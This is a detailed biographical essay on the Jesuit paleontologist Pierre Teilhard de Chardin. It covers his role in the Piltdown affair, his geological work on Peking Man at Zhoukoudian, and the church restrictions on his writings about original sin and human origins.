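# Pierre Teilhard de Chardin: the life and work of a Jesuit paleontologist whose books were held back

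## Training as a Jesuit and a geologist, 1881–1922

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) was a French Jesuit priest, geologist and paleontologist who worked for about twenty years in China, where he helped study the fossil humans of Zhoukoudian, known as Peking Man. He is more widely known for his religious and philosophical books, which argued that evolution has a direction and a goal. His order and the Vatican prevented their publication during his lifetime, and most people read them only after his death.

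### Obedience and permission to publish

The Jesuits, or Society of Jesus, are a Catholic religious order that dates from 1540. They vow poverty, chastity and obedience. In practice, obedience means that a superior decides where a man lives, what he studies and what post he takes. Teilhard's superior was the provincial of Lyons, who governed the Jesuits of that region. The provincial answered to the superior general, who led the whole order from its headquarters in Rome, the Jesuit curia.

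Above both men, the Holy Office had the final say on Catholic doctrine, subject to the pope. This Vatican department could examine any Catholic's writings, condemn a book, or press a religious order to deal with one of its members. A religious book also needed an imprimatur (Latin for "let it be printed"), a bishop's permission to publish, given after a censor had read the text. A Jesuit needed his own superiors' permission as well, so they could block a manuscript without the Holy Office ever issuing a judgment on it.

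### From Auvergne to ordination

Teilhard was the fourth of eleven children and grew up at Sarcenat, the family estate near Clermont-Ferrand, among the extinct volcanoes of Auvergne. His father collected rocks, insects and plants and encouraged the children to study nature. His piety came from his mother. Grim and Tucker's *Biography of Teilhard de Chardin* relies on his own recollections of his childhood. He recalled that at seven he treasured a piece of plow iron because he believed it would last forever. When it rusted, he threw himself on the lawn and wept, and he then turned to stones. Teilhard wrote this down decades later, when the search for something permanent had become a theme of his philosophy, so the story is better evidence of how he understood himself as an adult than of what he thought as a boy.

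Teilhard went to the Jesuit boarding school of Mongré, near Villefranche-sur-Saône, at twelve. In 1899 he entered the novitiate at Aix-en-Provence, the period of prayer and testing before a Jesuit's first vows. Grim and Tucker date those vows to March 1902, but other accounts give March 1901, which better fits the usual two-year novitiate. By then the French government had moved against the religious orders, and in 1902 his community went into exile on Jersey, a British island in the Channel. His eldest brother died that September and his youngest sister in 1904, and Teilhard considered giving up science for theology. As he later told it, his former novice master, Paul Trossard, persuaded him that science was a legitimate way to God.

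His superiors sent him to Cairo in 1905 to teach physics and chemistry at a Jesuit college. During his three years there, he collected fossils in the nearby quarries and in the Fayoum, a basin southwest of the city. His first article, "A Week in Fayoum", came out in 1907. That year a French correspondent presented shark teeth Teilhard had found to the Geological Society of France, with a new species under the name *Teilhardia*. At this stage he was a good collector but had no training in paleontology.

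From 1908 to 1912 he studied theology at Ore Place, a Jesuit house at Hastings on the English south coast. There he read *Creative Evolution* (1907), in which the French philosopher Henri Bergson described life as a creative impulse that pushes through matter and branches as it goes, with no final purpose. According to Grim and Tucker, the book replaced, for Teilhard, the old division between matter and spirit with a single movement through time. But Teilhard later wrote that it had only fed, briefly, a fire already burning in him. Unlike Bergson, he came to believe that evolution was heading somewhere.

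Teilhard formed these ideas at an awkward time for a seminarian. In 1907 Pope Pius X had condemned a broad range of new thinking as "modernism", and Rome later put *Creative Evolution* on the Index of Prohibited Books. Teilhard became a priest in August 1911, at thirty.

### Boule, the war and "Cosmic Life"

In 1912 he went to Paris and introduced himself to Marcellin Boule, professor at the National Museum of Natural History and a leading authority on fossil humans. Boule became his teacher. Teilhard took courses in geology and worked in the museum's laboratory on fossil mammals from the middle of the Tertiary, the period after the dinosaurs. He also joined the excavations of Henri Breuil, a priest and archaeologist who remained a friend.

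The war interrupted his training. France conscripted priests, and in January 1915 Teilhard joined a regiment of North African troops as a stretcher-bearer. One of his brothers had died in battle near Soissons before Teilhard reached the front. He served for almost four years, in places including Ypres, Nieuport, Verdun and Château-Thierry, and received the Médaille militaire and, in 1921, the Legion of Honor. His letters to his cousin Marguerite Teillard-Chambon describe exhaustion and horror, but also an exaltation that later readers will find harder to share. He told her that men on leave missed the front because it was the boundary between what people already knew and what was still taking shape.

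During this service, in 1916, he wrote "Cosmic Life", the first of his wartime essays. It starts from the claim that nobody stands apart from the universe. Matter and the whole history of life run through each person, and someone who becomes aware of this feels drawn toward the whole. Teilhard had felt that pull himself and saw two dangers in it. A person might dissolve into nature, which is pantheism, or a believer might react by turning away from the world and treating earthly work as a distraction from God. Teilhard proposed instead "a communion with God through the earth". St. Paul had described believers as the body of Christ, and Teilhard extended the image to the whole universe, which he thought builds up that body as it evolves.

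On this view, a geologist who was also a priest had a single calling, because research into the earth's past was itself part of evolution, and evolution had a religious goal. The essay thus supplied the goal that Bergson had left out. However, Teilhard took that goal on faith from Paul's letters, and one can accept the fossil evidence without accepting it.

Teilhard's superiors allowed him to take his final vows in May 1918, but his writings from the front puzzled them, according to Grim and Tucker, especially where he rethought evolution and original sin, the doctrine that all people inherit a fallen state from Adam. In 1919 he wrote that he cared less about spreading particular ideas than about spreading a spirit.

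### The doctorate

He left the army in March 1919, and the provincial of Lyons allowed him to continue in natural science. He studied geology, botany and zoology at the Sorbonne, continued his research with Boule, and from 1920 taught geology at the Institut Catholique, the Catholic university in Paris.

Teilhard received his doctorate in 1922, the same year he wrote a private note on original sin that would soon cause him trouble. His thesis dealt with the mammals of the early Eocene in France. The Eocene began about 56 million years ago, and in its first few million years several modern groups, including primates and the earliest relatives of the horse, appear in the rocks of Europe. He described the animals together with the deposits that held them, so the thesis belongs as much to stratigraphy, the ordering of rock layers by age, as to anatomy. Sets of mammal species change from one layer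 to the next, and a geologist who knows them can tell older beds from younger. Teilhard would need that skill in China, where much of his work was dating sediments.

### Piltdown

Before this formal training, Teilhard became involved by chance in the Piltdown hoax, one of the best-known frauds in the history of science. In 1909, as a student at Hastings, he met Charles Dawson, a Sussex solicitor and amateur fossil hunter. In December 1912 Dawson and Arthur Smith Woodward, keeper of geology at what is now the Natural History Museum in London, announced a new kind of early human with a human-looking braincase and an apelike jaw, found in a gravel pit at Piltdown. In 1953 three British scientists, Joseph Weiner, Kenneth Oakley and Wilfrid Le Gros Clark, showed that someone had filed down and stained the jaw of a modern ape.

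Teilhard dug at the Piltdown pit in both 1912 and 1913, as the timeline in the British Geological Survey's *Piltdown Man forgery* shows, though some accounts give only 1912 and others only 1913. On June 2, 1912, he joined Dawson and Smith Woodward there and found a flint implement and part of an elephant's molar. He returned to France in early July and was back in England in August 1913. On August 30, while the three men were searching for the missing teeth of the lower jaw, he picked up an apelike canine.

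At a medical congress on August 11, the anatomist Arthur Keith had ridiculed Smith Woodward's reconstruction of the skull. The new canine closely resembled the model that Smith Woodward had put into the jaw, and it silenced many of his critics. The tooth was a fake, like everything else from the site, and the elephant molar had most likely come from Tunisia.

Teilhard was still alive when the fraud was exposed, and his reluctance to discuss it aroused suspicion. Turrittin (2006), in *An annotated bibliography of the Piltdown Man forgery, 1953-2005*, lists eight authors who named him as a suspect between 1955 and 1991. One of them, the Harvard paleontologist and essayist Stephen Jay Gould, made the charge famous by arguing in 1980 that Teilhard had conspired with Dawson.

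Gould's main evidence was letters that Teilhard wrote to Oakley in 1953 and 1954. In them Teilhard recalled that Dawson had taken him to a second site in 1913 and said he had found a molar and small pieces of skull in the rubble there. But Dawson did not report the remains now called Piltdown II until 1915, when Teilhard was at the front. Gould inferred that Teilhard knew about these finds before Dawson claimed to have made them. He also pointed to Teilhard's near-silence on Piltdown throughout his career. The main exception was a short article in 1920, which raised the possibility that someone had deliberately broken the jaw's condyle, the knob that hinges it to the skull. Gould proposed that the motive was "a joke that went too far". In his account, a young Frenchman helped to fool the English experts, they believed the hoax, and confessing would then have ended his career.

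Tobias (1992) gives the most detailed reply in *An Appraisal of the Case Against Sir Arthur Keith*. Dawson had another site, Barcombe Mills, where he claimed to have picked up part of a skull on July 3, 1913, about a month before Teilhard arrived. The specimens under that label in Dawson's collection included two pieces of braincase and a molar, much as Teilhard remembered, along with two cheekbones that Teilhard did not mention. If Dawson took Teilhard to Barcombe Mills, the date in the letters is roughly right and the contradiction disappears. But Dawson reported only the one skull fragment in his letter that July, so he would have had to tell Teilhard more than he told Smith Woodward.

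Another explanation does not need that assumption. According to the Teilhard Newsletter's *Notes on Chronology of Piltdown 1913-1920* (1981), Smith Woodward took Teilhard around both Piltdown sites in August 1920. At seventy-two, Teilhard could easily have confused the two visits, and he warned Oakley that his memories were "a little vague". Under either explanation, the letters do not prove his guilt. Gould himself conceded that he would not have accused Teilhard directly because of the silence alone.

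Tobias also doubted that Teilhard knew enough to design the fraud, because Teilhard began systematic study under Boule only in late 1912. Tobias was trying to show that Keith was Dawson's accomplice, but he still thought it likely that Teilhard knew of a fraud.

The New Zealand newspaper The Press made a stronger claim in *Top scientist 'aided Piltdown hoax'* (1980), its version of a Reuter report. It reported that Teilhard had admitted in a letter that he and Dawson "manufactured" the specimens. The letters that Gould's critics and supporters quote contain no such admission. In one, dated November 28, 1953, Teilhard doubts that even Dawson was guilty and wonders whether a collector had thrown ape bones into the pit.

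In *New genetic and morphological evidence suggests a single hoaxer created 'Piltdown man'* (2016), De Groote, Girdland Flink and colleagues CT-scanned the specimens, compared the shapes of the teeth with those of living apes, and recovered DNA from the canine and the Piltdown II molar. Both teeth carried the same mitochondrial sequence, that of a Bornean orangutan. The tooth shapes also linked the molar to the jaw, so a single animal very probably supplied all the ape material. At both sites, the forger had packed cavities in the bones with gravel, plugged them with pebbles and fixed them with the same putty. De Groote and colleagues conclude that one person, most likely Dawson, made the fakes, though they leave open whether he acted alone.

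The canine Teilhard found probably came from the same animal as a molar that Dawson produced in July 1915, while Teilhard was carrying stretchers in the war. This DNA result counts against an older theory that Martin Hinton, a volunteer at the London museum, doctored the canine separately and had Teilhard plant it to expose the hoax. DNA cannot show what Teilhard suspected.

J. Francis Thackeray, a South African paleontologist, has kept open the question of whether Teilhard was involved in the Piltdown hoax. In *The Piltdown case* (2016), he notes that Teilhard found the canine in gravel that others had already searched, and that he left Piltdown out of an essay on human evolution published in January 1913. Just after the announcement, Teilhard also wrote to a friend that they should wait for the critics and that Boule would not be "taken in". Thackeray suggests that Teilhard knew of a joke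 at Dawson's expense. *Teilhard de Chardin, human evolution and "Piltdown Man"* (2019), also by Thackeray, returned to the subject through diagrams of human evolution that Teilhard published in 1943 and 1951.

The letter to the friend is the most interesting item here, but Teilhard could have written it without any secret knowledge. Several anatomists doubted from the start that the jaw and the skull belonged together. Boule came to share that doubt, and Teilhard took the same side in his 1920 article. As a student who had just entered Boule's laboratory, he had ordinary reasons to wait for his teacher's opinion.

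## Fieldwork in China and the study of Peking Man, 1923–1946

### The Ordos

Teilhard went to China at the invitation of Émile Licent, another French Jesuit, who first asked him in 1919. Licent had been collecting there since 1914 and had built a natural history museum in Tianjin, about eighty miles from Beijing. Grim and Tucker describe him as taciturn, unconventional in dress and more interested in collecting fossils than interpreting them, while Teilhard was sociable and wanted to know what they meant. Teilhard sailed from Marseille in April 1923, studied the museum's collection and soon reported on it to the Geological Society of China.

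In June the two men set out for the Ordos, the desert plateau inside the northern bend of the Yellow River. At Shuidonggou, on its western edge, they dug stone tools and animal bones out of thick beds of silt. Archaeologists already knew of farming villages in prehistoric China, but they had no site from the Paleolithic, when people hunted, gathered and made tools by flaking stone. Licent had found a few worked stones in Gansu in 1920, too few to describe a culture. Shuidonggou yielded enough tools to show how their makers worked, and the tools lay too deep in the sediment to be recent. The site is therefore usually considered the first evidence of a Paleolithic culture in China.

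The lowest levels of the site date from about 40,000 to 25,000 years ago, hundreds of thousands of years after Peking Man. Excavators in 1980 found blades, which are long, narrow flakes struck from a prepared block of stone. The technique may have spread south from the Altai mountains of Siberia.

During the same expedition Teilhard wrote "The Mass on the World", one of his best-known religious texts. In the desert he had no bread or wine for Mass, so he offered God the whole earth instead, with the day's labor in place of the bread and its suffering in place of the wine. The prayer expresses the argument of "Cosmic Life" as an act of worship.

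He returned to Paris in September 1924. His superiors ended his teaching there over his views on original sin, and by the spring of 1926 he was on a ship back to China.

### Who discovered Peking Man

Zhoukoudian, about fifty kilometers southwest of Beijing, is a limestone district where quarrymen had long found fossils. The Swedish geologist Johan Gunnar Andersson visited it in 1918. In 1921 his Austrian assistant, Otto Zdansky, found a human tooth there but kept quiet about it because he wanted to publish it himself. Zdansky later recognized a second tooth in material he had taken to Uppsala, and Andersson announced both at a meeting in Beijing in October 1926. Teilhard at first doubted that the teeth were human and wondered whether they came from a carnivore.

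Davidson Black, a Canadian anatomist at the Peking Union Medical College, had no such doubts. In October 1927 the excavators found another tooth, and within weeks Black had named a new genus and species, *Sinanthropus pekinensis*. This was a bold step on so little evidence, and it may have helped him raise money. With $80,000 from the Rockefeller Foundation, he and the geologists Weng Wenhao and Ding Wenjiang set up the Cenozoic Research Laboratory, named for the era since the dinosaurs, to study the site. Accounts date its founding to 1928 or 1929. The laboratory was housed in the medical college but belonged to the Geological Survey of China, which Weng headed. Weng had also drafted an agreement that the human fossils would stay in the country.

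Black was the laboratory's honorary director until he died in 1934, and Franz Weidenreich, a German Jewish anatomist who had fled the Nazis, succeeded him. Chinese scientists ran the excavations, and Teilhard was a consultant. Yang Zhongjian, who published in English as C. C. Young and had a doctorate from Munich, took charge of the excavations in 1928. Pei Wenzhong, who had graduated from Peking University that year, worked under him and later led the excavations. Jia Lanpo led them from 1935.

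On December 2, 1929, at about four in the afternoon on the last day of the season, Pei brought out a nearly complete skullcap, which confirmed that Zhoukoudian held an early human. In most accounts, Pei found it alone. But Jia heard from a technician that four laborers found a round bone first and that Pei then went down to look. In 1982, Pei credited one of the laborers, Liu Yishan. Teilhard does not appear in any of these accounts.

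Zdansky found the first tooth two years before Teilhard first went to China, Black named the species, and Pei recovered the skullcap. Popular accounts still often name Teilhard as the discoverer or come close to it. Macke (2020) credits the skull to "Teilhard's team" in *Religious Scientists*, a profile on the Vatican Observatory's website, though the team was not Teilhard's. Grim and Tucker give him a major role in the find.

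Teilhard contributed as a geologist and a specialist in fossil mammals. He and Yang worked out the order of the layers in the cave, and he identified and described many of the animals whose bones lay in them. He compared the deposits with others across northern China to date them. He also wrote about the finds for general readers. This writing did much to make both him and Peking Man famous, and it prompted complaints to Rome.

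### How old the cave is

In the 1920s nobody could measure the age of the cave in years, so the team had to date it by comparison. The main deposit, Locality 1, is a filling about forty meters thick. Teilhard and Yang divided it into layers on the principle that, in an undisturbed filling, each layer is younger than the one below it. The thirteen layers that geologists use today follow a scheme much like theirs, according to *Large-sized fossil hamsters from the late Middle Pleistocene Locality 2 of Shanyangzhai*. The fossils Zdansky had taken to Sweden could not be placed in the sequence without matching his earlier profiles to these layers. Teilhard and Yang thought his profiles corresponded to some part of their layers 5 and 6, but warned that an exact match was difficult.

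The cave's animal fossils also helped place it in order among the region's other deposits. Teilhard was studying fossils from Nihewan, an old lake basin northwest of Beijing, where three-toed horses still lived when the deposits formed. Zhoukoudian had none, so it was probably younger. But it contained extinct species missing from the loess, the yellow wind-blown dust that covers much of northern China, so it was probably older than the loess. These comparisons could not give the cave's age in years. The commonly used figure of about 500,000 years was an estimate. Macke's statement that Teilhard established an age of about 750,000 years must be a mistake, since that figure matches a much later measurement.

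The date comes from measuring two radioactive isotopes, aluminum-26 and beryllium-10, that cosmic rays produce in quartz near the surface. Once the quartz is buried deeply enough, production nearly stops. The aluminum decays about twice as fast as the beryllium, so the ratio between them shows how long the quartz has been underground. *26Al/10Be Age of Peking Man* reports six usable measurements on sediment and stone tools from Layers 7 to 10, with an average age of 750,000 years, give or take 90,000. The version published in *Nature* in March 2009 raised the average to 770,000. Bower reported at the time in *Peking Man fossils show their age* that this made the fossils roughly 200,000 years older than scientists had usually thought. The skullcap found in 1929 came from Layer 10, so it belongs to this older group.

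The ages of the upper layers are less certain. In *High-precision U-series dating of Locality 1 at Zhoukoudian, China*, Shen, Ku and colleagues dated sheets of calcite between the layers by the decay of uranium to thorium. They put a skull from Layer 3 at more than 400,000 years. Two older techniques had given only about 300,000 years for Layer 4, which lies underneath and should be older, so the dates conflict. Pure calcite is generally the more reliable material, and the 2009 result also supports the longer timescale.

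### Stone tools and fire

Teilhard's friend Breuil, an authority on the Paleolithic, came to the Peking Man site in 1931 and confirmed that people had worked some of the broken quartz. Excavators have since recovered more than 100,000 stone pieces from Locality 1. Most are waste from toolmaking, and the rest are mainly heavy choppers and simple flakes. Breuil also believed that Peking Man had made tools from antlers and jaws, but few colleagues agreed, and hyenas could have broken many of those bones.

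Boule, Teilhard's old teacher, accepted the tools as genuine but doubted that Peking Man had made them. In 1937 he suggested that a more advanced human had made them and eaten Peking Man. No fossils of such a human have been found in these layers, and researchers now take the tools as Peking Man's work. They still dispute whether he lived in the cave. In 2000 the American anthropologist Noel Boaz and his colleagues identified bite marks on two-thirds of the human fossils they examined and argued that giant hyenas had dragged in the bodies.

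The claim about fire has been more disputed. Pei reported ash and burned bones, Black published the findings in 1931, and for half a century most scientists accepted them as the oldest reliable evidence of humans using fire. In 1985 the archaeologists Lewis Binford and Ho Chuan Kun proposed that bat droppings in the cave had burned naturally. In 1998 a team looked in Layer 10 for the silica-rich particles that wood ash leaves behind and found none. In 2001 many of the same researchers concluded that the supposed ash was reworked silt and the supposed charcoal was plant matter that had rotted in standing water.

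Chinese archaeologists began new excavations in 2009 and found better evidence of fire higher up, in Layer 4, including particles of the kind missing from Layer 10. In *Evidence of Fire Use by Homo erectus pekinensis* (2022), Huang, Li and Gao used X-rays to test 23 bones, all but one from Layer 4. Strong heat makes the mineral crystals in bone more orderly, which sharpens the peaks in the X-ray pattern. The researchers measured this sharpness as one minus the ratio of the hollow beside a peak to the peak itself. In their earlier experiments, every bone heated above 600°C had scored over 0.3, and by their count 15 of the fossil samples did too. The highest scored 0.84, while an unburned bone from Layer 5 scored 0.15.

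Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the test has a weakness, because long burial can also sharpen the peaks. And a temperature can't show who lit a fire. The case for Layer 4 therefore rests on several kinds of evidence together, and on that basis the review *Evidence of Hominin Use and Maintenance of Fire at Zhoukoudian* calls it "clear-cut". The review leaves the lower layers to future work, so the evidence that first convinced Black and Breuil is still in doubt.

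Zhoukoudian no longer has the earliest known evidence of fire use. Archaeology's *Traces of Homo erectus Fire Use Dated to 1.8 Million Years Ago* describes burned bones from another cave that are more than twice as old as the evidence from Zhoukoudian. The researchers think the cave's occupants collected fire from natural blazes and could not yet make it.

### The lost fossils

War between China and Japan stopped the excavation after July 1937. The fossils stayed in the medical college, where Weidenreich had technicians make plaster casts while he described the bones in detail. In 1941, as war between Japan and the United States looked likely, Weng and the president of the Rockefeller Foundation persuaded the American embassy to ship the originals to New York. The fossils, from at least forty individuals, filled two footlockers, which left the college on December 4. U.S. Marines were to put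 them aboard the *President Harrison* at the port of Qinhuangdao. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor three days later, and the ship ran aground under Japanese attack before it could collect them. Nobody has found the footlockers since.

Teilhard took the news of the fossils' loss calmly. He wrote that the team had measured, X-rayed, photographed and cast every specimen, and that the loss was "more a matter of sentiment than a true tragedy for science". He was largely right about the study of anatomy. In 1996 two American anthropologists rebuilt the skull from casts alone.

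But a cast contains no protein, which scientists can now use to study how extinct humans were related. In May 2026 Fu Qiaomei's team in Beijing published an analysis of tooth enamel from six individuals of *Homo erectus*, the species to which scientists now assign Peking Man. The teeth were at least 400,000 years old and came from Zhoukoudian and two other Chinese sites. The NSFC, the Chinese state agency that funded the research, explains in *Chinese Scholars Make New Progress in the Study of East Asian Homo* (2026) that the team etched the enamel with acid, which left the shape of the teeth intact. The six were very similar to one another and distinct from Neanderthals and modern humans. They also shared a protein variant with the Denisovans, an extinct Asian people who interbred with the ancestors of some people alive today. The NSFC presents this as a deep genetic connection, but the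 proposed interbreeding between *Homo erectus* and Denisovans rests on a change at a single point in one protein. The missing fossils included most of the teeth that scientists could have used to test it further.

### The geology of China and the long expeditions

Peking Man took up only part of Teilhard's time. Between 1926 and 1935 he made five geological expeditions within China and worked out a history of the country's younger sediments. In the north, red clays containing fossils of three-toed horses lie under later reddish clays, and loess covers both. Travelling through Shanxi and Shaanxi, he and Yang followed the reddish clays from valley to valley and linked the upper ones to the cave deposits at Zhoukoudian. A geologist who found the same clay elsewhere could then estimate its age, even if it held few fossils. Teilhard also drew a geological map of China.

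The foreign expeditions let him test how far this sequence extended. In 1930 he joined the American Museum of Natural History's expedition to Mongolia under Roy Chapman Andrews, where he could compare the basins of the Gobi with those of northern China. From May 1931 to February 1932 he was the geologist on the Croisière Jaune, or Yellow Expedition, which the carmaker Citroën organized to demonstrate its half-track vehicles in Central Asia. The convoy chose the stops, which made careful excavation difficult, but the route gave him a continuous line of observations from northern China across the desert into Xinjiang. In 1934 he traveled up the Yangtze to Sichuan with the geologist George Barbour, extending the comparison south.

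In 1935 Teilhard extended his study of early humans in Asia beyond China. He joined Helmut de Terra in India, where a Yale and Cambridge expedition was trying to date stone tools by the river terraces and glacial deposits in which they lay. He then went to Java to see the work of Ralph von Koenigswald, who was looking for more remains of Java Man, the fossil human that the Dutch doctor Eugène Dubois had found in the 1890s. Few people had studied the deposits in both Java and China, and the comparison mattered because Weidenreich was arguing that Java Man and Peking Man differed no more than two living human populations do. Biologists later placed both in *Homo erectus*.

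Teilhard returned to the region with de Terra in 1937, first to Burma and then to Java again. The American archaeologist Hallam Movius was also in Burma, and in 1948 he divided the early Paleolithic world into a western zone with hand axes and an eastern one with choppers. His label for the East, "cultural retardation", has since fallen out of favor. Hand axes are indeed rare in East Asia, however, and archaeologists still argue over why.

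### Beijing during the war

Teilhard lived in Beijing from 1939 to 1946, and the city was under Japanese occupation for most of that time. Long expeditions were no longer possible. With his friend Pierre Leroy, a fellow Jesuit, he founded the Institute of Geobiology to protect Licent's collections and continue classifying the fossils. He used material he already had to write surveys of China's fossil mammals and early humans, among other works. He also finished *The Phenomenon of Man*, which later made him famous.

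By then he had a solid reputation among geologists. American, French and British expeditions kept inviting him, and in 1937 he received the Mendel Medal in Philadelphia for his scientific work. In 1940 the American paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson gave the name *Teilhardina* to an early primate from Belgium that Teilhard had described in the 1920s. Grim and Tucker call him one of the foremost geologists in the world, but they are admirers, and Grim has led the American Teilhard Association, so the judgment of his colleagues at the time is better evidence. His scientific papers fill eleven volumes, and most concern mammals and sediments. On human evolution he mainly interpreted fossils that other people had found.

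## Restrictions on his teaching and writing, 1922–1950

### The note on original sin

Teilhard lost his teaching post over a seven-page typescript that he had not written for publication. In spring 1922 he lectured on evolution at Enghien, a Jesuit house of studies in Belgium, and the discussion turned to original sin. Louis Riedinger, who taught dogma there, asked him to write down his views. Teilhard did so in early April and also sent the note to a few friends.

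Catholic teaching on original sin was based on a 1546 decree of the Council of Trent. It said that Adam, by disobeying God, lost holiness for himself and his descendants, and that his sin passes to everyone by descent. Most theologians took this to require monogenism, the view that all humans come from a single first couple.

*Teilhard de Chardin, Original Sin, and the Six Propositions* (Grumett and Bentley, 2018) explains that Teilhard saw difficulties with both Adam and the earthly paradise. Species emerge gradually and in groups, and Teilhard thought it extremely improbable that a new kind of animal would begin with one individual. He also could find no place or time free of suffering and death, because the physical and living world forms one connected whole and they run through it as far back as anyone can look.

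He then considered three alternatives. In the first, Adam and Eve lived outside the natural world and entered the animal kingdom when they fell. In the second, the fall broke a more spiritual creation into scattered matter, and evolution is now reversing that process. Both ideas could keep a personal Adam, but only in a past that nobody could ever reach. Teilhard preferred the third, in which original sin was not a single event. In this view, God creates by uniting scattered things, and whatever is still being made is imperfect, so evil accompanies creation. Adam and Eve then represent humanity on its way to God.

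Teilhard admitted that this left out an individual Adam and a first fall, unless they stood for a moral crisis that came with the first human intelligence. He thought his version took sin more seriously, because it extended sin to the whole universe. His critics thought it removed the sin altogether, because no particular person had done wrong. The Church teaches that Christ came to undo an actual fault, and Prats (2019) writes in *Le Phénomène humain de Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, un mémoire scientifique?* that without it the whole doctrine collapses. Rome was therefore defending something central to the faith.

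### The case of 1924–1925

A still unidentified person sent a copy of the note to the Jesuit curia. In June 1924 Gabriel Huarte, a professor of dogmatic theology at the Gregorian University in Rome, judged the note's main idea heretical. On September 2 the curia told Jean-Baptiste Costa de Beauregard, the provincial of Lyons, to find out whether Teilhard had written it. If he had, Costa was to get Teilhard's written promise never to say or write anything against the traditional teaching on original sin, even in private.

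Teilhard, just back from his first expedition to China, replied in November that his ideas were only provisional, and Costa vouched for his loyalty. The superior general, Włodzimierz Ledóchowski, was not satisfied. He warned Costa in December that if Teilhard persisted, the order would have to expel him and report him to the Holy Office. Ledóchowski believed a Catholic had to dismiss in advance any hypothesis that contradicted the faith, so he did not accept that the ideas were harmless because they were hypothetical.

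Teilhard answered Ledóchowski directly on January 13, 1925. He disavowed whatever in the note contradicted dogma and promised to withdraw the half-dozen copies in circulation. But he wrote that the dogmatic texts did not solve his problem, and that he could not deny what he saw of evolution "without real sin". He asked to explain himself to a theologian they both trusted. Ledóchowski instead ordered two written reviews of the note, and both were unfavorable. One reviewer, the German biblical scholar Augustin Bea, objected less to the geology than to a modernist theology he thought close to pantheism.

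In April Ledóchowski decided that Teilhard could not go on teaching at the Institut Catholique. Costa gave him the news in Lyons on May 15, along with an instruction to return to China the following Easter. Teilhard apparently also received six propositions to sign at that meeting. Historians knew that they existed but had never seen the text until Grumett and Bentley published it from the Jesuit archives. In summary, it reads:

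1. Adam, the first man, lost his holiness when he disobeyed God in paradise.
2. His sin harmed his descendants as well as himself.
3. It passes to everyone by descent, not by imitation, and each person has it as his own.
4. The whole human race therefore comes from one first parent, Adam.
5. Faith is above reason, but the two can never truly disagree.
6. Advances in knowledge can never give a dogma a different meaning from the one the Church has always understood.

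Propositions 1 to 3 come from the Council of Trent, and 5 and 6 from the First Vatican Council of 1870. The fourth, written for the occasion, includes an admission that the Church had nowhere explicitly defined it, along with the claim that the first three clearly imply it.

On June 12 Teilhard wrote to his friend and mentor Auguste Valensin, a fellow Jesuit, that five of the six statements gave him little difficulty. The fourth made a claim about biological descent, and everything he knew of science counted against it. He expected the Church to abandon this claim, as it had abandoned the beliefs that the sun circles the earth and that Noah's flood covered the whole globe. In those cases it had given up a picture of the world and kept the doctrine. He could therefore sign only with the reservation that the statement was open to essential revision. He asked Valensin whether he should say so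 openly, and leaned toward doing so as "the only stance that would be truly honest".

The paper he signed on July 1, 1925, contains no such statement. He wrote by hand that he accepted the propositions "in the full sense that the Holy Church gives to them" and had always meant them to prevail over scientific truth. Grumett and Bentley find the reservation in the words "full sense", because the Church had never defined the fourth proposition. The letter to Valensin makes this reading plausible, but nobody in Rome could have guessed it from the wording. Ledóchowski replied that the signature had brought him "great joy".

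Grumett and Bentley call the demand an illegitimate use of power, because Ledóchowski required more than the Church had defined. Kenneth Kemp, an American philosopher, counters that the fourth proposition follows from the Council of Trent and that Catholics owe assent to more than formal definitions. He adds that whether humanity began with one couple is partly a question of what God did, which science cannot settle alone. Grumett answered in 2019 that the Church leaves room for theologians to debate what follows from its definitions, and that a superior who closes this debate exceeds his authority.

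### Who was behind the case

The two sides also disagree about who started it. Grumett and Bentley call the Holy Office the "prime mover". They rely mainly on a 1970 book by René d'Ouince, who was later Teilhard's superior in Paris. According to d'Ouince, Cardinal Merry del Val, the secretary of the Holy Office, had a copy of the note and pressed Ledóchowski to act. D'Ouince got this account from the geologist Christophe Gaudefroy. Gaudefroy had reportedly heard it from Alfred Baudrillart, the rector of the Institut Catholique, who had heard it from Ledóchowski. Grumett and Bentley add that in 1923 the Holy Office had quoted the same two councils against a French biblical scholar.

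Kemp searched the registers of the Holy Office and found complaints about other Jesuits but nothing about this case. In letters to Costa in December 1924 and June 1925, Ledóchowski wrote as if no one had yet made a report to the Holy Office. The earliest known copy of the six propositions is in Huarte's letter to Ledóchowski of April 2, 1925, which mentions no outside source.

Grumett replied that missing papers do not refute d'Ouince, because officials in Rome could have settled the matter in conversation. He also found it strange that Huarte, a professor, advised on punishment as well as doctrine, and suggested that Huarte was acting for the Holy Office. Grumett still considers its involvement "more likely than not", but concedes that neither side has established where the propositions came from.

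The surviving documents fit Kemp's account better. In October 1926, Baudrillart wrote in his diary that Ledóchowski said he had stepped in when a complaint to the Holy Office was imminent. Baudrillart was writing much closer to the events than d'Ouince, who published his story more than forty years later. *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, cible insaisissable du Saint-Office (1931-50)* (Prats, 2024) dates the first Holy Office file on Teilhard to May 1931. Prats thinks Ledóchowski kept Teilhard at a distance so that his writings would never reach the Holy Office. If so, the Jesuits acted alone in 1925, but out of fear of what the Holy Office might do.

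### Complaints about human origins, 1929–1937

In January 1927, after returning to China, Teilhard learned that he would not regain his teaching post. He could visit Paris, but he spent only about three of the next twenty years in France. He mostly avoided discussing original sin in print, but his articles on human evolution, including those on Peking Man, caused further trouble.

In "What Should We Think of Transformism?" (1929; "transformism" is an older word for evolution), Teilhard wrote that fossils and anatomy made no reasonable sense unless humans and other primates were historically linked. He also predicted that monogenism would gradually take a form science could accept. A Jesuit superior in China sent the article to a colleague in Italy, and a complaint reached Ledóchowski, who consulted three reviewers. One thought the article unsafe, another found nothing positively wrong with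 it, and the third objected that Teilhard had understated the Church's grounds for believing in a historical Adam and Eve. In August 1930 the curia told Teilhard to retract the article.

The most persistent critic was Agostino Gemelli, a Franciscan with medical training who had founded the Catholic university in Milan. On April 29, 1931, he wrote to Pope Pius XI, mainly about Édouard Le Roy, a philosopher at the Collège de France and a friend of Teilhard. He added that Teilhard evidently believed humans had descended from apes. The next month he sent the Holy Office a twenty-page opinion on Teilhard alone.

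Gemelli accepted that species change, but he considered the animal origin of humans an unproven hypothesis, no stronger than its opposite. He did not object to specialists debating it in technical journals, but Teilhard also wrote for the general public. Gemelli worried that these readers might mistake the hypothesis for established truth, especially given Teilhard's standing as a scientist and a Jesuit. The worry was reasonable, but Gemelli underrated the evidence, which by 1931 strongly favored descent from other primates.

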